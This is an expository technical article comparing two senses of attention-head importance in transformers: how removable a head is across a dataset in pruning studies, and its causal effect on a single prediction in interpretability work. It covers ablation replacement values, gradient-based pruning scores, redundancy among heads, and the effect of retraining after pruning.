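# Attention head importance: removability across a dataset versus causal effect on a single prediction

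## What an attention head does and what it means to remove one

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. Each layer has several heads side by side, which move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Researchers study heads by removing them and measuring what changes, and they do this for two purposes. Some want a smaller or faster model, so they look for heads they can remove while barely lowering its score on a test set. Others work in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs, and want to know which heads produced a particular answer. Both groups talk about a head's "importance", but a head can be important in one sense and not in the other.

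### From text to logits

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its output is one number for every token in that vocabulary, the token's logit. A higher logit means a more probable next token. To get actual probabilities, a function named softmax exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

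Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

Each token position in a transformer has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. Each layer adds to it, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers this way, and most later work on heads uses the same description.

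An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the residual stream. Only attention heads move information from one position to another.

A head does this in two steps. For the token at position $i$, it first computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights are positive and add up to one, and they come from comparing a vector derived from position $i$ with a vector derived from each position $j$. The head then takes a weighted average of what stands at those positions and converts it into something it can add to the stream:

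$$r_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h\, W_V^h x_j, \qquad \text{Att}_h(x)_i = W_O^h\, r_i^h$$

The weights fix where the information comes from. The matrices $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ fix what gets copied and in what form.

GPT-2 small, an old 124-million-parameter model often studied in this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144. Newer models fit the same description but have more parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count heads and MLP blocks together and get 234 components for Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 for Qwen3 4B.

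### Why a head has an off switch

Ordinary transformer code does not add heads up one by one. It joins their intermediate vectors $r^h$ end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix, because that runs faster. Elhage and colleagues point out that the result is identical. Cut the large matrix into blocks, one per head, and the product becomes a sum:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^h\, r^h$$

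So the attention output of a layer is a plain sum with one term per head, and nothing prevents an experimenter from putting a switch in front of each term. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did this with a mask variable $\xi_h$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$\text{MHAtt}(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{N_h} \xi_h\, \text{Att}_h(x)$$

When every $\xi_h$ is 1, this is the original model. Setting one of them to 0 removes that head's term but leaves the model's weights unchanged. This is a form of ablation, which means replacing a component's output with another value to see what changes. Testing every head on its own takes one evaluation per head, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, so GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, needs 144 passes over the test data.

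The switch has to come before the output matrix. After multiplication by that matrix, every entry of the layer's output mixes contributions from all the heads, so zeroing a head-sized slice removes a little of each head instead of one whole head. Putting the switch after the matrix is an easy mistake to make in code. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found it in an existing implementation that nobody had audited.

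The sum also extends to the whole model. The final residual stream is the embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP block, and the unembedding is a linear map, so each logit splits into one contribution per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

$$z = W_U \Big( x^{0} + \sum_{l,h} \text{Att}^{l,h} + \sum_{l} \text{MLP}^{l} \Big)$$

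(Models also rescale the stream just before this step, in an operation known as layer normalization. The split is exact only if one treats the scaling factor as fixed.)

This formula describes one run of the model, so subtracting a head's term from it does not generally give the effect of removing the head. Later heads and MLP blocks take the residual stream as their input, and they compute something different once the stream changes. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note on Columbia University's computer science site, explains this in detail. The stream is a sum of all the contributions so far, but after an intervention, nonlinear functions recompute every later contribution. Some models also have backup heads, which contribute more to the answer once another head is removed.

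### One prompt and one number

Most of the ideas in this subject are easier to follow on a single example, and the field has a favourite:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The sensible next token is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues named this task indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). A model can solve it with a simple rule of collecting the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. The dataset fills 15 sentence templates from a list of 100 English first names. Every name is one token long, so each has a single logit, and prompts from the same template line up position by position.

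The usual measure of success on such a prompt is the logit difference, the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong one. For the example it is

$$LD(x) = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$$

Under softmax, a logit difference of $LD$ makes the right name $e^{LD}$ times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small's mean logit difference over 100,000 IOI prompts is 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

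Subtracting John's logit from Mary's cancels anything that raises both names equally, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Some components presumably help predict that a name comes next without helping choose between the two people, and that contribution drops out of the difference. The difference also changes smoothly, so partial effects show up. However, it can shrink either because Mary's logit fell or because John's rose, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also looking at the two logits separately.

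### What goes in the head's place

Removing a head means replacing its output with another value, possibly zero, because the later layers still use the sum that includes it. Here $h(x)$ is the head's ordinary output on prompt $x$, and $LD(x;\, h \leftarrow a)$ is the logit difference when an experimenter overwrites that output with $a$. Four choices of $a$ are common.

The simplest replacement for a head's output is zero, which is what the mask variable uses. Training does not make zero a neutral value. A head's output may be far from zero on every input, and Wang and colleagues warn that later components may depend on its average value as a constant offset. Removing that offset can do damage unrelated to the names in the prompt.

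The second choice is the head's mean output over a dataset, $a = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[h(x')]$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, compares this with zero ablation by splitting the head's output into its mean and its variation around the mean, $h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, so whatever is constant across the dataset survives. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats this as an advantage because it lets an experimenter leave generic grammar intact and isolate one task.

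The choice of dataset matters a lot in mean ablation. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so a mean over IOI prompts would still indicate that some name occurs twice, which is half of what the model needs to solve the task. Wang and colleagues instead took their means over sentences with the same grammar but three different names, so no name was repeated.

Third, in resample ablation, the experimenter replaces the head's output with its output on a random other input, $a = h(x')$ with $x'$ drawn from the dataset, and averages the results over many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that this is quite different from mean ablation. Mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the model on that average, while resample ablation runs the model with each replacement and averages the effects. If $f$ stands for everything downstream of the head, mean ablation gives $f(\mathbb{E}[a])$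 and resample ablation gives $\mathbb{E}[f(a)]$, which generally differ when $f$ is nonlinear. Resampling also uses only values that the head outputs on some text, whereas the mean of a hundred different name vectors may be a vector it never outputs.

The fourth choice, activation patching, takes the value from a paired prompt that the experimenter has written to differ from the original in one chosen respect. The difference between the two prompts determines what a patch can detect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, make the pair by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", the second name in the sentence, whereas the old answer was the first. A patch from this prompt can therefore detect heads that carry either the identity of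 the missing name or its position. Exchanging the two names throughout ("When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to") changes the identity but keeps the position.

(Terminology varies here. Heimersheim and Nanda also use "resample ablation" for patches from a paired prompt. In what follows it means a random input.)

A hypothetical head shows how much the choice matters. Suppose its only direct effect is to add 2 to the logit of whichever name is correct, and we ignore how later layers respond.

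- With zero in its place, Mary loses 2 and the logit difference falls by 2.
- The dataset mean spreads the 2 thinly and evenly over all the names, Mary and John included, and the difference again falls by 2.
- A random input about Alice and Bob also costs Mary 2, but it pushes up "Alice", a name that is not in the sentence.
- Zhang and Nanda's paired prompt makes the head add 2 to John. The difference falls by 4.

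The head and its function are the same in all four cases. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It does harm by *deletion* when it removes information the head carried about this input. It does harm by *spoofing* when it inserts false information, so that later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or in a way that never occurred in training. They argue that a measure of importance should capture only deletion.

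Replacing a head's output with zero, its mean or its output on a random input deletes everything the head carried about the prompt, because none of these values depends on the prompt. The three differ only in how much they spoof. Using the head's output on a paired prompt may leave some of the information in place, because the paired prompt shares most of its words with the original. Li and Janson propose a fifth value, the constant that does the least damage on average over the dataset. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, so any extra damage from zero, the mean or a random input must come from spoofing.

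### Can the model do without it, and did it help?

The first of the two questions is whether the model can do without this head over a dataset. Pruning studies ask it, and they have found many heads removable. With $S_D$ for the model's score on dataset $D$, such as the share of correct answers, the quantity is

$$\Delta_D(h) = S_D(\text{full model}) - S_D(\text{model with } h \leftarrow 0)$$

The second question is whether this head helped produce this output. For one prompt $x$ and its pair $x'$, a common way to measure that is

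$$E(h, x) = LD(x) - LD(x;\, h \leftarrow h(x'))$$

A positive value means that the head's output on this prompt favours Mary over John more than its output on the other prompt does.

$\Delta_D$ is a single number for a whole test set, whereas $E$ applies to one sentence. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) describes this as the difference between global and local interpretation, and gives the example of a medical system that decides whether one patient should have surgery. The clinician needs to know what drove that decision, which an average over thousands of exam questions does not show.

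The two measurements also use different replacement values. Pruning deletes the head, and a deleted head adds nothing to the sum, so zero is the right replacement for testing its effect. For the question about Mary, zero would remove the head's part in choosing the name along with anything else the head does for the sentence. Using a well-chosen pair of prompts instead changes the head's part in choosing the name and leaves most of its other effects alone.

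The last difference is which outcome is measured. Suppose removing a head cuts the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5. The odds on Mary over John drop from about 33 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, so the model has lost most of its preference for Mary. But a score that only records whether Mary ranks above John does not change. If the two logits were closer to begin with, removing a head with a tiny effect could flip the ranking, and by this score that head would account for the whole answer.

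These choices are often made together, but they don't have to be. For example, a study can patch activations one prompt at a time and still report only an average. The standard method for finding the parts of a model behind a skill, as Wu and Barez describe it, uses paired prompts and often the logit difference, then averages over a dataset. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) objects that averaging assumes the model handles every example by the same mechanism, and that the procedure never checks this assumption.

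## How pruning studies score heads over a dataset

The claim that most attention heads are dispensable dates from 2019, when Michel and colleagues added a mask variable to every head in two trained models so that they could switch heads off. One model, which they call WMT, translates English into French. It has three types of attention layer: within the encoder, which processes the English sentence; within the decoder, which generates the French one; and from the decoder to the encoder. Each type has 6 layers of 16 heads, for a total of 288 heads. The other model, BERT, has only an encoder, with 12 layers of 12 heads. They had trained it further on MultiNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither.

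### Removing one head, then fifteen

For each head, they set $\xi_h$ to 0, ran the model on the test set and compared its score with the intact model's. They scored translation with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlaps with a human one. The intact model scored 36.05. Of the 96 heads in the encoder's self-attention layers, only eight changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount when removed, and removing four of those raised it. The most harmful removal lowered BLEU by 0.53. Most of BERT's heads could also be removed one at a time with little change in accuracy.

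The significance threshold was 0.01, so about one of those eight heads would be expected to reach it by chance alone. Removing a head with "no significant change" may also still have a small effect, because a test set of this size can't detect a difference of a few hundredths of a BLEU point.

Next they switched off all but one head in a layer, trying each head in turn as the one to keep, and reported the best result. Performance dropped little for most layers of the WMT model, and none of the twelve changes in BERT was statistically significant. The main exception was the WMT model's last layer of attention from decoder to encoder, which is the last point where the decoder receives information from the English sentence. Keeping only the best head there lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU.

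Choosing the best of sixteen heads on the test data overstates how well a layer performs with only one. When Michel and colleagues chose the head on one dataset and measured performance on another, the loss from reducing that layer to one head grew to 18.89 BLEU. Only half of the WMT model's layers could be reduced to one head without a significant change, though all of BERT's still could.

They also repeated the single-head removals on a second test set for each model, with text from a different domain. The effects of removing a head on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, and they took this as a sign that the most important heads are "universally" important. That interpretation is generous, because at a correlation of 0.5 one set of effects accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other, and both sets test the same task.

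### Turning the switch into a dial

Michel and colleagues then removed multiple heads from across the network. Because 288 heads have too many subsets to test them all, they ranked the heads by a score and removed a tenth of the total at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring.

Their score treats $\xi_h$ as a dial that can take any value between 0 and 1. Let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the loss on input $x$, the number that training drives down, such as the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the right output. Removing the head turns its dial from 1 to 0. If the loss were a straight line in $\xi_h$, its slope at 1 would give the whole effect:

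$$\mathcal{L}(x;\, \xi_h = 0) - \mathcal{L}(x;\, \xi_h = 1) \approx -\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h = 1}$$

The dial affects the loss only through the term $\xi_h\, \text{Att}_h(x)$, so the chain rule turns the slope into a product of two things that are easy to get:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} = \text{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \text{Att}_h(x)}$$

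The first factor is the head's output. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, which gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest, and how fast. The product is large when the output has a large component along a direction that strongly affects the loss. One normal forward pass and one backward pass give both factors for every head. Attribution patching, a fast way to estimate a head's effect on a single prediction, uses nearly the same arithmetic.

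The importance score is the average size of this slope over the data. With $s_h(x) = \partial \mathcal{L}(x) / \partial \xi_h$ for the slope on input $x$, it is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\, |s_h(x)|$$

Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take the absolute value of a head's effect on each input before averaging. Suppose a head lowers the loss by 0.2 on half of the inputs and raises it by 0.2 on the other half. The signed average is zero, so the head would be among the first pruned, even though it affects every input. The average of the absolute values is 0.2. The plain score difference $\Delta_D$ also lets gains and losses cancel, because it compares two averages.

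The absolute value also has a drawback because it discards the sign. A head that hurts the model on every input scores as high as one that helps by the same amount on every input, so pruning by $I_h$ can keep heads that the model would do better without.

### Nearly any head alone, but not most heads together

When heads were removed in order of $I_h$, the WMT model lost about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% (roughly 58 heads each) before the score dropped noticeably. Removing more heads sharply reduced performance. The share that could be removed safely depended on the task. BERT could lose about 60% of its heads on SST-2, a dataset for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and about 50% on two other datasets.

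How many heads could be pruned also depended on where they were. Pruning more than 60% of the WMT model's decoder-to-encoder attention heads was catastrophic, but BLEU stayed around 30 with 80% of the heads pruned from either encoder self-attention or decoder self-attention.

So almost every head could go by itself, but most of them could not go together. There's no contradiction here. Write $\Delta_D(S)$ for the drop in score after removing a whole set of heads $S$, and suppose heads $a$ and $b$ supply the same fact, which later layers need from only one of them. Then

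$$\Delta_D(\{a\}) = \Delta_D(\{b\}) = 0, \qquad \Delta_D(\{a, b\}) > 0$$

If two heads do the same job, each scores zero because the model can still use the other, but deleting both will break the model. Michel and colleagues account for this in their definition, which calls a head "redundant given the rest of the model" if the score without it is comparable to the full model's. The popular version of their finding, that most heads are useless, omits the condition that the rest of the model stays in place.

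The same problem affects any ranking computed once on the intact model, because each removal changes the model around the remaining heads. Guo and Sheridan (2026) showed in *Greedy-Gnorm* that pruning a single head from BERT also shifts the gradients in other layers, so their method recomputes its gradient scores after every removal. When it kept about 20% of BERT's heads, accuracy at classifying financial news by sentiment fell from 96.8% to 90.1%. They compared the method with random pruning and with a ranking by how spread out each head's attention is, but not with their own score computed only once, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from recomputing.

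### Three rankings of the same heads

The slope can also be a very poor estimate of the effect of removing a head entirely. Suppose a model chooses between two names with a logit difference of 8, and one head contributes 7 of it. The loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-8})$, or about 0.0003. Scaling down the head's output slightly barely changes this loss, so extrapolating from the slope suggests that removing the head would raise the loss by only about 0.002. Removing it leaves a logit difference of 1 and a loss of 0.31, an increase more than a hundred times the estimate.

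Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, use a score that follows the whole path instead of the slope at its end. They scale all the attention weights in a layer from 0 up to their actual values in 20 steps, take the gradient at each step and average. With $A_h$ for head $h$'s matrix of attention weights, $A$ for those of all heads in the layer, and $F$ for the probability of the correct label, this gives an attribution for every pair of tokens that the head connects:

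$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Summed over all the heads in a layer, these attributions equal the change in the correct label's probability as the layer's attention goes from nothing to full strength. For pruning, though, Hao and colleagues don't use a sum. A head's score is its single largest attribution on each example, averaged over the examples:

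$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max\big(\text{Attr}_h(A)\big) \right]$$

One strong connection between two words is therefore enough to save a head.

They ranked BERT's heads by this score, by the change in accuracy from removing each head, and by what they call the Taylor method, a version of Michel and colleagues' gradient score. Each ranking used 200 held-out examples.

| Ranking | What it measures on one input | How it combines inputs | Work needed for BERT's 144 heads |
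|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Whether the answer is right with the head removed | Signed, so gains and losses cancel | One extra evaluation per head |
| Taylor score | Slope of the loss with the head at full strength | Average of absolute values | One forward and one backward pass |
| Attribution | Largest attribution of any token pair | Average | 20 gradient steps per layer |

Attribution did much better than accuracy difference and about as well as the Taylor score. Attribution and the Taylor score differed most under extreme pruning. On MultiNLI, with only 10% of the heads left, accuracy was about 60% with attribution and about 40% with the Taylor score. Random guessing among the three labels gets about a third right.

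Accuracy difference came last even though it is the only one of the three scores that measures the effect of removing the head. Michel and colleagues also found that $I_h$ gave a better pruning order than measured score differences. A likely reason is that accuracy changes only when an answer flips between correct and incorrect. On 200 examples it moves in steps of half a percentage point, so most heads tie or differ by noise, and their order is close to arbitrary. Also, the effect of removing a head on its own, even if measured accurately, does not determine the effect of removing it after fifty others.

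Hao and colleagues also compared important heads across tasks. Three sentence-comparison datasets had largely the same important heads, but the important heads for film reviews differed from those for two of these datasets. The ranking of heads therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

### From BERT to language models

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan et al., 2022) applied the gradient score $I_h$ to OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter language model, because its 4,608 heads were too many to remove one by one. Average accuracy over 14 tasks barely changed until about 70% of the heads had been removed.

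The rankings for different tasks all correlated positively, but some only weakly. For two commonsense tasks, COPA and Winogrande, the least similar ranking was that of ReCoRD, a reading comprehension task, with a rank correlation of only 0.13. Using ReCoRD's ranking to prune heads for either commonsense task worked up to 50% but failed badly at 70%. However, more than 70% of ReCoRD's top 30% of heads were also in the top 30% for each of the others. The correlation can be low despite this overlap because, over thousands of heads, it depends mostly on how the rankings order the unimportant ones.

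Later work on smaller open models uses harder tests, and the results look less favorable to pruning. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (Liu and Liu, 2025) prunes heads by position instead of scoring them individually. In Llama-3.1-8B, it disables attention in the top 8 of 32 layers, which contain a quarter of all heads. It removes only the parts of these heads that compute attention weights, so each token passes on just its own value, and it multiplies the result by a factor $\alpha$ chosen separately for each layer.

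The effect of pruning depends heavily on which layers are pruned. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, the model averaged 60.4% on six multiple-choice benchmarks after the top 8 layers were pruned, against 32.7% for the bottom 8. The choice of $\alpha$ matters as much when the model has to write its answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the pruned model got 1.3% with $\alpha = 1$ and 36.2% with tuned values. The same attention patterns were missing in both cases, so most of the damage at $\alpha = 1$ came from what the experimenters had left in the heads' place. This is again the distinction between spoofing and deletion. In three of the eight layers the best $\alpha$ was 0, meaning the model did best with no attention output from those layers.

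Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, repeated the 2019 test of removing one head at a time on three current architectures and scored the models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Heads that put most of their attention on the first token of the text could nearly always be removed without lowering the score, and the deeper layers had many such heads. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Sok and colleagues argue that it goes to the first token, which carries no meaning. Their pruning method removes the heads that put the most weight there.

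Both methods preserve performance well on multiple choice but much less well on GSM8K. Liu and Liu average their multiple-choice figures over six benchmarks, and Sok and colleagues average theirs over eight.

| Study and model | Pruning ratio | Multiple choice, before and after | GSM8K, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Liu, Llama-3.1-8B | 1/4 | 65.6% → 64.0% | 49.7% → 36.2% |
| Liu and Liu, Qwen2-7B | 1/7 | 67.6% → 66.8% | 78.3% → 62.2% |
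| Liu and Liu, Gemma2-9B | 1/7 | 69.1% → 69.0% | 68.3% → 30.0% |
| Sok and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | 1/8 | 64.8% → 64.1% | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Sok and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 1/8 | 64.9% → 64.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% |

The heads removed from Gemma2-9B look almost perfectly redundant on multiple choice alone, but removing them cuts the model's accuracy on GSM8K by more than half. Liu and Liu explain that picking an option from a short list is easier than writing text, where the model has to choose every token from its whole vocabulary. They also use answer length to explain why accuracy falls more on GSM8K than on TriviaQA, a quiz with answers of about 16 tokens. A maths solution can run to 256 tokens, and the model can make a mistake at each one. If pruning added a 1% risk of a fatal error at each token, 85% of 16-token answers would avoid such an error, but only 8% of 256-token answers would.

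### Scoring heads by reasoning

If pruning hurts reasoning most, one response is to score heads on reasoning. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, do this with a method named Causal Attribution Pruning. They mask each head in turn and record the average rise in loss on a few hundred maths, commonsense and science questions:

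$$\Delta(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \mathcal{L}\big(f^{\text{mask}(h)}(x),\, y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, y\big) \right]$$

This is the earlier test of removing one head at a time, but with a smoother measure than accuracy. In both models tested, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, fewer than 20% of heads scored high. In Llama-3-8B, the high-scoring heads were mainly in layers 11 to 14 and at the beginning and end of the network, while most heads in layers 15 to 27 scored near zero.

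They then convert each head's score to a factor between 1 and 10, multiply the size of every weight in the head by that factor, and set the weights with the smallest results across the whole model to zero. A low-scoring head loses many of its weights but usually keeps some. They don't delete whole heads because a few mistaken deletions were enough to make performance collapse.

Sheth and colleagues compare Causal Attribution Pruning with Wanda, a standard method that ranks weights by their size and the strength of their inputs. With 20% of Llama-3's weights removed, Causal Attribution Pruning scored 70.8% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and Wanda scored 43.9%, compared with 81.1% for the intact model. On GSM8K at the same level, Wanda did better, 72.1% to 65.4%. On Mistral, the two methods were within about 1.5 points of each other at both 10% and 20%. When Causal Attribution Pruning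 removed 50% of Llama-3's weights, GSM8K accuracy fell to 0.5%, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from about 6 to 428. They attribute this failure to the MLP blocks, which are not scored directly but given the average score of the heads in their layer.

These numbers are noisy, so the largest gains are hard to trust. Llama-3 pruned with Wanda scored 12.6 points higher on GSM8K with 20% of its weights removed than with 10% removed. Mistral pruned with the new method scored 34.2% on ARC-Challenge with 10% of its weights removed and 52.6% with 50% removed.

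Even a score based on reasoning depends on which tokens it includes. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested small models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. Loss on the final answer is a poor way to score heads in these models. The chain of thought usually ends by stating the answer, so the model only has to copy it, and the loss is close to zero whatever the head does. A ranking from the answer tokens barely resembled one from the reasoning tokens. In the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, pruning by the answer-token ranking lowered GSM8K accuracy by 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points more than pruning by the reasoning-token ranking. The results for two 7-billion-parameter models varied too much between runs to be conclusive.

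Even with the better ranking, accuracy on GSM8K fell by half once 12 to 15% of heads were removed. A preliminary check in the same work also casts doubt on the idea that any single head can be removed without much loss. Removing only the top-ranked head lowered one 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%. Mishra draws no conclusion from this, because the check had few controls and didn't separate bad reasoning from garbled output. Of three early-layer heads picked at random in a larger model, one lowered accuracy by 45 points when removed by itself.

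### Facts about the smaller model

A successful pruning experiment shows that a particular smaller model still gets a particular score. That is what someone compressing a model needs to know, along with how much time or memory the pruning saves. Removing half of BERT's heads made it 17.5% faster on large batches but only about 2% faster on single inputs. Liu and Liu's pruned Llama ran 16.7% faster on texts of 65,536 tokens. Zeroing scattered weights, as Sheth and colleagues do, often saves no time on ordinary hardware. In many recent models, several heads share some of their parts, so *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes each such group as a whole.

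None of this tests whether a removed head was doing anything in the original model, which is especially clear when the pruned model is retrained. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) removed heads at random from translation models and BERT, then trained the models further. Removing 75% of the heads lowered the translation models' scores by less than 1 BLEU, and removing half of BERT's heads lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. They also tested whether it mattered if they kept the heads in layers that earlier work had called important or removed mostly those heads. With a quarter of all heads removed, the translation model scored 29.62 BLEU when the important ones were kept and 29.43 when they were the main ones removed. With three quarters removed, the scores were 28.48 and 28.35.

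The further training changed the weights of all the remaining heads by roughly equal amounts, so the experiment shows that a network can learn to work without the important heads, not that those heads had been idle. The same problem affects methods that learn a gate for each head while the rest of the model adapts. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that once the remaining heads have changed enough, they no longer match the original heads one to one.

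When heads are pruned without retraining, the remaining weights don't change, but the score is still a total over a dataset. It doesn't show what a head contributed on any one input, or whether other heads compensated for its removal. Some scores deliberately filter out rare cases. Sheth and colleagues split their questions into a few groups and take the median across groups, because masking a head sometimes makes the loss jump on a handful of examples, which made the rankings unstable. That makes sense for choosing which heads to prune, but someone trying to explain the model's answer to one of those examples would want to start with the head whose masking caused the jump.

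## What it means for heads to be redundant

In Michel and colleagues' sense, a head is redundant if the model performs about as well when that head alone is removed. This can happen for different reasons. The head may do nothing, or it may do something useful that another head also does. It may also belong to a group of heads that is sufficient for the task, when a different group that doesn't include it is also sufficient.

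A made-up model with seven heads can show all three. Suppose it gets the answer right whenever

$$(p \text{ or } q)\ \text{ and }\ \big((a \text{ and } b)\ \text{ or }\ (c \text{ and } d)\big)$$

where each letter means that the head is switched on. The seventh head, $e$, isn't in the formula. The model still works with any one of the seven switched off, so all seven count as redundant, but only $e$ is idle. Heads $p$ and $q$ duplicate each other. Head $a$ has no duplicate, because neither $c$ nor $d$ can take its place beside $b$. The model can spare $a$ only because $c$ and $d$ together offer another route.

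A set of heads is sufficient if the model still does the task with all other heads turned off and its MLP blocks left on. The smallest sufficient sets here are $\{p,a,b\}$, $\{p,c,d\}$, $\{q,a,b\}$ and $\{q,c,d\}$. Six of the seven heads belong to at least one of these sets, and no head belongs to all four.

In a real model, it is hard to show even that a component is idle, because the result can depend on the replacement value. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) zeroed 12 neurons (single entries inside MLP blocks) in a small Qwen3 model answering questions about capital cities. This shrank the gap between the logits of the right and wrong options by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with their values from other questions changed almost nothing, because those values hardly vary between questions. The neurons supply a near-constant signal that the answer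 depends on, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about the particular question.

### Pruning while the other heads adapt

In a well-known paper, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the working heads from the rest. They studied translation models whose encoder has 48 heads, and multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$. They wanted to penalise the number of nonzero gates, known as the $L_0$ norm. Gradient descent can't work with this number, because moving a gate from 0.5 to 0.4 doesn't change it.

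So they made the gates random. During training, each gate takes a value between 0 and 1 from its own distribution, which has some probability of giving exactly 0 and some of giving exactly 1. Training adjusts the parameters $\phi_i$ of these distributions, and the penalty becomes the expected number of open gates, which does change smoothly:

$$L(\theta, \phi) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda \sum_i \big(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\big)$$

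Here $\theta$ stands for the model's ordinary weights, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Each gate ended up either almost certainly open or almost certainly closed, so the heads with closed gates could be removed.

Voita and colleagues continued training a trained model under this penalty. When they pruned only the encoder, they froze the decoder so that it couldn't compensate for the pruned heads, but they let the encoder's weights change. The pruned model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model with 10 of the 48 encoder heads on the WMT English–Russian data, and within 0.25 BLEU with 4 heads on film subtitles.

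The surviving heads mostly had recognisable roles. Positional heads put their largest attention weight on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads found a word's grammatical partner more often than guessing from the usual distance between the two words would. The best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for guessing. One head in the first layer pointed to the rarest words in the sentence. With 17 encoder heads left, at least one head still filled each of these roles.

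However, several heads tracked the same grammatical relation in the full model, so some of this work was duplicated before pruning. As pruning went further, positional heads began to track grammar as well. A surviving head may therefore perform a function that a different head performed in the original model.

### Two kinds of damage

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* contrasts this result with one by Kovaleva and colleagues, who disabled heads while leaving the others unchanged. In their experiments the most important head in a layer tended not to have an interpretable attention pattern. The proposed explanation is that the two groups defined importance differently. With $\mathcal{L}_{-S}$ for the loss when the set of heads $S$ is missing, the two definitions are

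$$D_{\text{frozen}}(S) = \mathcal{L}_{-S}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta), \qquad D_{\text{adapted}}(S) = \min_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}_{-S}(\theta') - \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

The adapted damage can never be larger than the damage without retraining, because keeping the old weights is always an option, and it can be far smaller. Michel and colleagues found that removing more than 60% of the heads that connect the decoder to the encoder was catastrophic. Budhraja and colleagues removed 71% of such heads at random, along with about a third of the others, and lost only 0.09 BLEU after retraining. The models and languages differ, but retraining is the most likely reason for such a large gap.

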